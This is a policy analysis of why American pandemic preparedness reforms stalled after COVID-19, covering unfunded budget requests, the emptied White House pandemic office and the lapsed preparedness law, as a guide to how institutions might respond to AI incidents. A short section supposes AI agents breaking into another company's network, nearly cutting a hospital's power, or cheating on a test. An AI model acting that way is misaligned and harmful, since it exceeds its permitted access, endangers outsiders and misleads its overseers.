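# Why pandemic preparedness reforms stalled after COVID-19, and what that predicts for the response to AI incidents

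## What it means for institutions to learn from a disaster

Pandemic preparedness is the staff, money, plans, stockpiles and surveillance that governments maintain between outbreaks so that they can respond to the next one. COVID-19 tested that capacity almost everywhere at once. Governments reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). Many deaths were missing from the official counts, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Estimates that include later years are higher, and Clark and Johnson Sirleaf (2024), in *No Time to Gamble*, cite one of more than 28 million.

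Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which gave WHO's member states its recommendations in May 2021. The wider reform agenda that year consisted of standing funds, an office to coordinate the response, an official inquiry, a treaty, faster vaccines and better surveillance. The panel thought that poorer countries needed another $10–15 billion a year from abroad. Donors had spent $374 million of aid on preparedness in 2019. In 2024, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf described the package as "only partly opened".

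The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, declared in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that "the world is not safer from pandemics". The board closes this year. Governments largely agree with its assessment. In a July draft of the UN General Assembly's declaration on pandemics (United Nations, 2026), heads of state call the world "still insufficiently prepared". The Assembly adopted the declaration in October with only three countries voting against it, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*. Efforts to measure preparedness are also weak. One academic consulted for the Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) said, "Everybody is measuring something. But it seems like nobody really owns anything."

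How safe the world is depends on the risks it faces as well as the effort put into reform. A country can build a good laboratory network and still face more danger than before if outbreaks become more frequent or neighbours stop cooperating. The verdict that the world is "not safer" therefore does not show which reforms failed, or why.

### Attention, windows and focusing events

Public health specialists use the phrase "panic and neglect" for the way money and attention surge during an outbreak and fall away after it. In *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 that had already criticised this pattern, and they list the usual causes. Governments underestimate the risk, budgets are tight, a country that pays for global safety keeps only part of the benefit, and preparing for a hypothetical threat is hard. They add that the problem has worsened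 since COVID-19, as many societies have moved from indifference to active resistance against public health measures. The danger remains, and modellers in the same volume put the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at roughly 20 per cent over the next decade.

"Panic and neglect" is a fair description, but it doesn't explain why some reforms escape that cycle. Political scientists and economists have studied this question since the 1970s.

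*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. At first, only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become optimistic that government can soon fix it. Later they learn how much a solution would require, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from the status quo. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By then, another issue has usually begun to alarm the public. The original problem, still mostly unsolved, enters what Downs called a "twilight realm of lesser attention".

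He wrote that bodies created during the alarm "almost always persist" after that point. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which dated from the War on Poverty of the 1960s and was still running programmes after the public had lost interest. But Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea by using the US Government Manual to code every founding, replacement and closure of a federal organisation from March 1933 to July 1982, a total of 2,071 events. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity after the peak averaged 66 per cent more than before it, so the surge did have a lasting effect. But they counted only organisational changes and deliberately left out budgets and headcounts,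 so their data would not show the decline of an office that kept its name but lost its staff.

Downs also thought that only certain problems go through the cycle: those that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. COVID-19 fits this description badly because it disrupted nearly everyone's life, but preparedness for the next pandemic fits rather well. In a quiet year, hardly anyone suffers from a lack of preparedness, other programs compete for the money, and stockpiling masks is not exciting.

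In political scientist John Kingdon's scheme, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out, a policy window opens briefly when three mostly separate streams join: the problems competing for officials' attention, the proposals specialists have ready, and the politics of elections, interest groups and national mood. For example, Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989. The spill made the problem undeniable and created the political will to deal with it, and in 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and handles spills. If nobody had drafted a proposal by then, public anger might well have faded before Congress acted.

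Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis that helps draw attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland defined it more narrowly in 1997. He described a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that actual or possible harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw.

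By that standard, COVID-19 was an unusual focusing event, as DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues point out. It was harmful enough, but the harm was global, American officials had weeks of notice, and health agencies knew before the public did. It still took over the agenda, and Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. Nearly all of this was relief, and in their view none of it changed institutions in ways that would prevent a repeat. They found only modest learning, most clearly when Congress loosened the rules of a small-business loan scheme after firms complained. But they thought Congress was likely to reform the public health system once the pandemic receded.

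A new law is therefore weak evidence that a government has learned from a disaster. Birkland (2013), in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses to disaster into five patterns, only one of which he counts as learning. Governments may change policy at once without studying the event, as Congress did with the USA Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They may publish an investigation that states the obvious or covers for officials. They may investigate and reorganise separately, as when the Department of Homeland Security was created two days before the commission on the attacks. Sometimes they investigate well and then do nothing. Occasionally, a careful inquiry leads to changes that follow from its findings. Birkland's example is the board that examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, whose report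 led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely. He calls reports that officials produce mainly for show "fantasy learning documents".

The five can look alike, with hearings, a thick report and perhaps a signing ceremony. Telling whether institutions learned from a disaster or only discussed it requires tracing how the event led to a finding, and how the finding led to a changed rule or routine. Learning from one disaster can also leave a country less prepared for another. *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?* (2008), which Birkland co-wrote, connects the poor response to Katrina with the turn to "homeland security" after 2001, which had drawn attention away from natural hazards and weakened the capacity to manage them.

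### Why enacted reforms come undone

A reform can be based on a real lesson, be enacted, and still be gone ten years later. The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms after their enactment, in fields that included taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and government procurement. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argues that the reforms that lasted changed the politics of an issue by destroying its old policy subsystem, the settled arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups around it. For example, when Congress deregulated the airlines, it abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their business around competition. Soon few people had both the desire and the means to bring back the old regulation.

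He deliberately chose hard cases. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes them as reforms on behalf of the general public, with no powerful group supporting them and often one opposing them. Pandemic preparedness is a similar case. When a preparedness office works well, most people never hear about the outbreak it contained. The people it saved do not know it saved them, so they will not write to their representatives when its budget comes up.

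Such reforms lack "positive feedback", in which the people who benefit from a policy organise to defend it. Patashnik applied this idea to the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, in the Watson Institute's *Healthy change* (2016). Retired people identify with Social Security and regard their benefits as earned. By contrast, the Affordable Care Act had passed on a partisan vote, combined several programmes, and treated different groups differently, so its feedback was "fairly anemic". He expected erosion more than repeal. In 2017 the Senate voted down repeal, and a few months later Congress cut the penalty for going uninsured to zero.

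Feedback can also work against a policy, which may gain opponents faster than supporters. The resistance that Sharma and colleagues describe suggests that this happened with some pandemic measures. Downs's account does little to explain it, because the public he describes loses interest rather than returning to dismantle policies.

### Five tests and four outcomes

Institutional learning, then, is a lasting change in rules, budgets, staff or routines that people made because of an event and that would work in the next one. Whether a change is lasting is the easier half to check. Five questions, the durability tests, do most of the work:

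1. Is the reform in law?
2. Does it have recurring money?
3. Does it have staff?
4. Do people use it between emergencies?
5. Has it survived a change of leadership?

In a hypothetical example, a country passes an act in 2022 creating an Outbreak Forecasting Office. The legislature gives it $90 million from an emergency fund, enough for three years. The office hires 60 people, 50 of them on contracts that end when the money runs out. Every week it sends hospitals a forecast of respiratory admissions, which managers use to plan beds and shifts. In 2023 the office passes three of the five tests: law, staff and use. It fails the test of recurring money, and it has not yet faced a new government.

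In 2025 the emergency money runs out just as a new government comes in. The office shrinks without any minister having to repeal anything. Contracts lapse, ten people remain, the weekly forecast becomes irregular because staff lack time, and hospitals stop relying on it. By 2026 little remains except the act. If hospitals had paid a yearly fee for the forecast from the beginning and built their rosters around it, the new government would have saved less money by letting the office decline and would have faced many angry hospital managers.

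The five tests do not carry equal weight, so counting passes can mislead. A reform that fails on money also loses its staff and then falls out of use. Use between emergencies matters most politically, because it gives a reform the defenders that Patashnik looks for. The leadership test has to wait until there is an election or a new leader. None of the tests shows whether a reform is any good. A hasty measure that taught nobody anything could pass all five, so Birkland's sequence from event to finding to change also has to be checked.

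After a few years, a reform has usually met one of four outcomes. It was never funded, though it was planned and perhaps announced. It was created and then emptied, like the forecasting office, so the law or the name remains but the money, staff or work is gone. It was reversed when someone in authority cancelled it or legislated the opposite. Or it became entrenched, which means it is hard or unattractive to undo because people use it, depend on it or are bound by it.

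Emptied reforms should be kept distinct from reversed ones, because a reversal requires a decision that somebody has to answer for, while a reform can be emptied simply because nobody renews it. Peters and Hogwood used a different set of outcomes (maintenance, termination and succession), under which an emptied office could pass as maintained. Their idea of succession is still a useful warning that an abolished office may continue under another name, so one has to track the work rather than the office.

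### A serious but bounded AI incident

A serious but bounded AI incident is one in which an AI system does real harm to outsiders, or comes close to doing so, but people contain the incident within days or weeks and the wider economy and government keep working. An example would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into another company's network and engineers shutting it off within the week. A near miss would also count, such as an agent coming one step from cutting a hospital's power before an operator notices.

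In this report, "AI incident" excludes minor failures, such as a chatbot's wrong answer that someone catches in time, or a model that cheats on a test inside its developer's own computers and affects nobody else. It also excludes events that kill on a mass scale, stop a country's payments for months, or involve a system that nobody can switch off, because the institutions that ought to learn from them might be damaged themselves or busy with the emergency for years. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs, are excluded too because there is no single event to contain.

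DeLeo and colleagues classify crises by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. They expect little learning from short, sudden crises, which would include a bounded AI incident, because the issue drops off the agenda so quickly. Their example is the 2002–2004 SARS outbreak, but they did not test this expectation by measuring how policy changed afterward. The Exxon Valdez spill and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia were also sudden, yet both led to substantial changes. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events seldom create an opportunity for policy change while repeated experience does, which would make a series of AI incidents more promising than any one of them. An AI incident may also fail to meet part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since the company involved will often know about it well before officials or the public.

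COVID-19 is an awkward guide to how institutions would respond to an AI incident. Judging by size alone, if at least 15 million deaths did not make reforms last, a contained break-in should do less. But the pandemic's size also brought exhaustion, enormous bills and a backlash, and a small incident would bring less of each. Whether a small incident could serve as a warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe that moves people to act against a larger danger of the same kind, is a separate question. We use the cases to examine what people did while attention lasted to make a reform hard to undo, and whether a serious but contained AI incident would leave them the time and the will to do the same.

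## The American spending plans that Congress did not fund

In September 2021, during the Delta wave, the Biden administration published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, its plan for the next pandemic. The administration estimated that it would cost $65.3 billion above existing budgets over seven to ten years. Nearly two-thirds of that was for vaccines ($24.2 billion), treatments ($11.8 billion) and tests ($5 billion). The domestic public health system would get $6.5 billion, mostly for staff and laboratories. The goal was to be able to design, test and authorise a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of detecting a threat. Designing and testing the first COVID-19 vaccines had taken 314 days. An office called Mission Control would manage the work in the manner of the Apollo programme.

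### Three requests, each with a different fate

Biden's original proposal was about twice what his officials asked Congress for in September 2021 (Stolberg, 2021). In July, a group of Democratic senators including Elizabeth Warren had asked their leaders for "at least" $30 billion (NY1, 2021). By the time the plan came out, the administration wanted at least $15 billion immediately and the rest from later budgets. It hoped to get the $15 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, told reporters that he was "very optimistic" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2021).

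The reconciliation bill was Build Back Better, a package of social and climate programmes. Democrats cut it that autumn to satisfy their most reluctant senators, and they cut preparedness funding by a much larger share than the bill as a whole. The version the House passed in November had about $10 billion for public health, including only about $3 billion for pandemic preparedness. In December Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed in a Senate split 50–50, announced that he would not support the bill, which left it without the votes to pass. The following summer he agreed to a smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy and health insurance subsidies but nothing for pandemic preparedness.

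By then the administration had asked again, this time for more money. Its fiscal 2023 budget, published in March 2022, sought $88.2 billion over five years, including $81.7 billion for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). That is nearly $18 billion a year, compared with the $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year that the 2021 plan had implied. The administration wanted mandatory funding, which a law provides outside the yearly spending bills, so that preparedness would not have to compete with other programs for room in those bills. Congress never passed the law needed to provide it.

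Congress gave the existing programmes modest raises instead. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have few ordinary buyers, got $950 million for fiscal 2023, about $200 million more than the year before. In March 2024, BARDA was set to receive another $65 million and the national stockpile of medical supplies another $15 million. Axios (2024) reported those increases and wrote that much of Congress "has moved on from pandemics". The main preparedness law had also lapsed by then.

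### Emergency money and recurring money

The same Congresses had spent trillions of dollars on COVID-19, but most of it was one-time money. In an emergency supplemental, Congress approves money outside the yearly bills, usually for a particular event, and labels it emergency spending so that it does not count against the agreed limits. The label makes the money easier to pass, but it also keeps the money out of the figure from which next year's negotiations start.

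Suppose a state laboratory has a recurring grant of $5 million. Budget negotiations for the next year start from that amount, and anyone who wants to spend less has to propose a cut and defend it. If the money came from a supplemental appropriation instead, the laboratory starts the next year with nothing. Its director has to secure the full $5 million again after the emergency has ended, or let the new staff go. Without the funding, the laboratory still has its sequencing machines but has nobody to run them and no money for reagents.

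Appropriators distinguish regular funding from one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists $209.9 billion of base funding for fiscal 2027 and, separately, $1 billion of emergency money to help poor households with energy bills. In defence, the administration had asked for nearly $69 billion as one-time mandatory spending, and the committee moved it into the regular budget to make it "stable, sustainable, and predictable", according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, called deterrence "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash" when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the bill. Pandemic preparedness arguably also needs more than one-time funding.

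Biden's requests would have solved only part of this problem. The five years of mandatory money would have begun in fiscal 2023 and run out in 2027, and Congress would then have had to decide whether to renew it. Some of what the money bought would have lasted longer. The 2021 planners warned against factories that stand idle until a pandemic, and wanted plants that make ordinary vaccines in quiet years and switch over when needed. Such plants would have had customers between emergencies, and those customers would have had a reason to defend them.

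The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a different remedy in a 2025 review of the economics of disaster preparedness, summarised in Dinerstein's *We Were Warned. We Still Failed*. He wants a Pandemic Trust Fund that pays out automatically when an outbreak meets set criteria and that the government refills later. He assumes that politicians will keep acting late, because voters seldom reward readiness and a successful precaution looks like an overreaction afterwards. He points out that even Operation Warp Speed, which financed the first American COVID-19 vaccines, had to take money from other programmes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already has a small reserve for outbreaks, to which Congress added $25 million for fiscal 2026. A much bigger reserve would save weeks at the start of a pandemic, but it would not pay laboratory staff in the years before, which was part of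 the purpose of the failed requests.

### What Congress pays for now

Most of the federal money for medical preparedness goes through the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that handles health emergencies. It received $3.7 billion for fiscal 2026, the year that ended in September, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* gives the main lines, here in millions of dollars:

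| Programme | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | President's request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against identified threats | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | 10 | 10 | 327 |

The CDC's share for fiscal 2026 included $735 million in preparedness grants (mainly for state health departments), $139 million for its own preparedness work, and $30 million for outbreak forecasting and a data platform. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies* lists these sums along with $360 million for public health infrastructure more generally.

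Combined annual funding for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile rose from about $2.1 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.9 billion in fiscal 2026, or roughly 40 per cent before adjusting for inflation. But the extra $800 million or so a year is only around a tenth of what the 2021 plan would have added annually.

The table shows a deep cut to BARDA in the 2027 request, but it does not adjust for money that the administration wants to move between budget lines. The request would cut BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile by $582 million. It would add $607 million through an increase for pandemic preparedness and biodefence and a new management office, which would take over the stockpile's salaries. The outright loss is the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals prepare for emergencies and which ASPR would eliminate. The House Appropriations Committee wants to add $105 million for developing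 and buying medical countermeasures. The Senate committee published its text only on 16 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

A recurring budget line also helps only if the agency is willing to spend the money. In the 2026 agreement, appropriators told HHS to consult them before terminating grants and to give at least three days' notice before announcing a termination.

### Whether voters care about preparedness

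The best-known explanation for the gap between relief and preparedness spending is that voters reward only relief. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with records for nearly all 3,141 American counties. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending by programme and damage from natural disasters. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood control, hurricane planning and training for firefighters. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

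Their basic model, slightly simplified, was:

*vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share*

Vote share is the share won by the president's party. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election, as logarithms of dollars per person (plus one dollar, so that zero spending stays at zero). The county effect controls for whatever is constant about a place, such as lying on a hurricane coast, and the year effect controls for whatever affected the whole country in a given year. The regression therefore tests whether a county voted differently when it had received more money than usual.

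Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1 per cent increase in that spending over the previous two election cycles was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. One per cent of two cycles' preparedness spending was $6.7 million, which gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle. The benefit continues in later cycles, but they assumed that it shrinks by 6 per cent a year as levees wear out, and they discounted future benefits by 4 per cent a year.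 Adding up all future cycles on those assumptions gives about $15 per dollar. This is an average over past projects, and they accept that additional spending would probably prevent less damage per dollar, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

In these data, relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for something collective. Forgetfulness alone does not explain how voters behaved, because relief spending had much the same effect whether the researchers counted three years of it or only the last. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, even though it was clear who deserved the credit. This pattern fits what happened in 2021. In March Congress sent most Americans $1,400 each, and in the autumn it cut back a plan whose benefits would have been shared rather than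 paid to individuals.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not want preparedness. Healy and Malhotra studied election results and did not survey voters. In two large national surveys, in 2021 and 2023, Gilens and colleagues found that big majorities supported more spending on prevention, including when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents preferred hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention to those who spent on relief. The support covered epidemics as well as floods and fires, and it appeared before COVID-19, at its height and after attention had faded. Because surveys tend to overstate support for worthy causes, the researchers also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed as often as other measures did.

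Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that they attribute the remaining opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness, whether or not people have lived through a disaster. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

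The two sets of findings are compatible, because a voter can favour prevention when asked about it in a poll or on a ballot and never learn that the president spent money on it. For a politician deciding where to put $15 billion, though, the election result is what counts, so Healy and Malhotra's account of the incentives holds up better than their account of what voters want. The incentives account is still limited here, because their data contain no pandemic and cover presidents, whereas Congress turned the money down. In a preliminary analysis of Senate elections, the estimated effect of preparedness was also near zero, but too imprecise to settle the question.

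Their evidence also suggests that the incentive can change temporarily. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 per cent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, after experts had warned about the levees for years. Late that year, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern.

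### Why the requests failed

Public exhaustion only partly explains the lack of funding. It fits 2024, when Axios reported that Congress had turned to other issues, but the preparedness money in Build Back Better was shrinking while more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. The surveys also found that public support for prevention outlasted the emergency, so if anyone had lost interest by late 2021, it was legislators.

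Unspent relief money hurt the administration's requests, mostly the second. On the 2021 press call, a reporter asked whether earlier relief bills could help pay for the plan, and Lander said only that the administration would seek new money. In March 2022, weeks before the $88.2 billion request, Mitt Romney and 35 other Republican senators demanded an account of what had happened to the COVID-19 money already approved. House leaders then dropped $15.6 billion of emergency COVID-19 funding from a spending bill because their own members objected to taking back aid promised to states to help pay for it. A much larger request to prepare for the next pandemic had little chance when Congress could not agree on funding for the current one.

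Critics could also fairly call the requests badly justified, but thin detail can hardly have been decisive, since Congress had passed $2 trillion of relief within weeks in March 2020. The general case for the 2021 plan was strong. The planners reasoned that a $16 trillion pandemic every 20 years costs the country $800 billion a year. They did not estimate how much of that loss the plan would prevent, but on their own numbers it would pay for itself by preventing about 1 per cent. Their funding table gave a sum for each of twelve headings but none for the 35 items beneath them, and it labelled the estimates preliminary. The published plan put Mission Control in HHS, while Lander told reporters the same day that its home was "still a question being thought about".

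Inflation and the deficit mattered more. Consumer prices rose 6.8 per cent in the year to November 2021, Manchin cited both inflation and the national debt when he rejected the bill, and the Democrats could not pass it without his vote. These pressures explain why the whole package had to shrink, but not why preparedness had already lost four-fifths of its $15 billion by the time the House voted, or why it got nothing in 2022 from a bill that provided hundreds of billions.

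The lack of strong defenders is a better explanation for why preparedness lost out. Clean energy had manufacturers, unions and environmental groups behind it, and millions of people stood to lose their insurance subsidies. Preparedness had the support of scientists and some senators, but the White House had other priorities. Patashnik found the same weakness in reforms made on behalf of the general public. The programmes that did grow are consistent with this explanation, since BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile all buy from companies that lobby every year. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry group, asked Congress for $1.4 billion for BARDA in fiscal 2026. BARDA got $1.05 billion, which was still $35 million more than the year before.

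## The White House pandemic office and the lapsed preparedness law

While Congress was turning down Biden's budget requests, it passed one organisational reform. The bipartisan PREVENT Pandemics Act, passed as part of the December 2022 spending law, required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). Negotiators dropped an earlier draft's provision for a commission of inquiry into COVID-19.

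OPPR's job was to coordinate the departments that share responsibility for outbreaks. When bird flu reached American dairy cattle in 2024, for example, the Department of Agriculture dealt with the herds and the CDC with the infected farm workers, and neither could give the other orders. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former official explained the need for a White House office by saying that "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge".

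### From the 2018 closure to the 2026 appointment

The White House had opened and closed a similar office before. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, Barack Obama's National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and security policy, set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence. Trump's NSC dissolved it in 2018 and reassigned some of its staff. Health experts later argued that the closure contributed to the erratic federal response in early 2020, as TIME recounted in January 2025. Biden restored the directorate by executive order when he took office in 2021. The 2022 act gave OPPR stronger legal protection, because a president cannot use an order to abolish an office that a statute requires.

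OPPR opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general. It cost about $2 million a year to run, and Biden asked Congress for $6.2 million to hire more people in 2025. Counts of its staff vary. NOTUS reported 15 at the peak in 2024, TIME reported 18 in January 2025, and a former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, gave more than 20. Of TIME's 18, 14 were career officials on temporary assignment from other agencies, so most of the staff could leave without anyone dismissing them.

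Trump had told TIME in April 2024 that he would "probably" disband such an office, which he saw as a "way of giving out pork". He thought the country had learned a lot from COVID-19 and could mobilise when it had to. He did not need to disband the office, because the staff left. More than half were due to leave by his inauguration. His administration inherited six people and named no director, and all six had gone by the end of June 2025.

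News outlets reported in February 2025 that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, would run the White House pandemic office, and NOTUS still describes him as its head. According to Think Global Health, he instead ran the NSC's biosecurity directorate, with a small team that gradually left. He resigned in July 2025, which left that directorate empty as well.

The pandemic office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during outbreaks of measles, hantavirus and Ebola, the administration put Sara Brenner, previously the second most senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in charge of it. The administration also sent Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, back to the NSC. Brenner came on loan from HHS, and a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that she was there to assist with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks". That is emergency response, whereas Congress had created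 the office mainly for the work between emergencies.

She may already have left the pandemic office. On 10 November, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as director and the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant. On 30 November, the administration named her acting head of the FDA. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) mentions neither the pandemic office nor a successor there.

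### Whether other councils could do the work

The administration has told its critics that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council handle preparedness together, in partnership with the agencies. This is a reasonable way to organise the work, and a reorganisation does not in itself weaken preparedness. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* points out that presidents have divided responsibility for biological threats differently since the 1918 influenza pandemic, and that a separate pandemic office had split preparedness from the rest of biodefence, which the NSC already handled.

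The staff did not move with the work. According to the same article, up to thirty White House staff worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, and after the cuts there were times when no official worked solely on biosecurity, a detail the article attributes to the *Washington Post*. The administration's defence may describe its plan accurately, but for much of the year after Parker resigned, the White House had hardly anyone to carry it out. By the summer of 2026 it had two specialists, both of whom former officials described to NOTUS as experienced and capable.

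The office's outbreak response playbook also went to the NSC in 2025. One former official believed the administration was consulting it again but did not know how closely anyone was following it. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group openly critical of the administration, filed records requests in July to find out which plan is now in force.

### The delayed policy on gain-of-function research

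The lack of staff may have done the clearest harm to one of Trump's own priorities, restricting gain-of-function research. Such research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more transmissible or more harmful, often to learn how it might evolve or to help design vaccines. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. He gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 90 days to revise the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, 120 days to replace the policy on federally funded research, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that isn't federally funded.

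The last of these deadlines passed in November 2025. OSTP had still not released the new guidelines for researchers when NOTUS looked into it in July 2026. A former official blamed turnover among the people working on these issues at the NSC and OSTP. Former officials said OPPR had helped push this sort of policy through the government under Biden.

The research policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out at the end of that month. It is dated 20 July, 441 days after the order instead of 120. It bans federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that produce, or run a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might have such an outcome, a single new review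 body must first judge that it falls outside the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy also set new deadlines, giving agencies 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to universities and other research institutions. These deadlines fell in October and November, and it is not yet clear whether the agencies met them. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to complete their own guidance. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance is out and the review body exists. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, the suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. For privately funded research, the policy provides only for a working group to explore the options.

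It is hard to tell how much of the delay resulted from the empty offices. Trump had given the task to OSTP, not OPPR, and the subject divides scientists. The Chinese report cites Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* includes an objection from the American Society for Microbiology that the policy's broad categories would hinder work on future outbreaks. Even a fully staffed White House might have struggled to draft it. The staffing explanation also comes from former officials, who may be inclined to think that their old jobs mattered. Still, a lack of interest cannot explain the delay, because the president had asked for the policy and set the dates himself. A shortage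 of people to settle disputes between agencies is at least a plausible reason it took more than three times as long as he had ordered.

### A preparedness law that ran out in 2023

The law establishing the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) remained in force, but the office had no staff. By contrast, the core authorities of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) expired in 2023, although most of the staff in its programmes have kept working.

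The act grew out of the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Some of the federal disaster medical teams that responded on September 11, 2001, had no clear direction and waited at staging areas away from where responders needed them (ASPR, 2026). Supplies from the national stockpile, however, reached New York within seven hours. Congress passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 and created Project BioShield in 2004. Katrina exposed further weaknesses in 2005, when hospitals had to evacuate patients while communications and transport were failing.

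In 2006, Congress combined many of the earlier reforms in PAHPA. The act created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, whose organisation is now ASPR, and put the disaster medical teams under it. It also created BARDA and gave a legal basis to the Medical Reserve Corps, local units of volunteers who train before emergencies. Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019. According to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), the 2019 version wrote into law the interagency body that decides which threats the country needs drugs, vaccines and tests for.

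In American law, an authorisation sets up a programme and states how much Congress may give it, often only until a certain date, while an appropriation provides the money. Congress regularly funds programmes whose authorisations have expired, as it has done for BARDA and the stockpile since the lapse.

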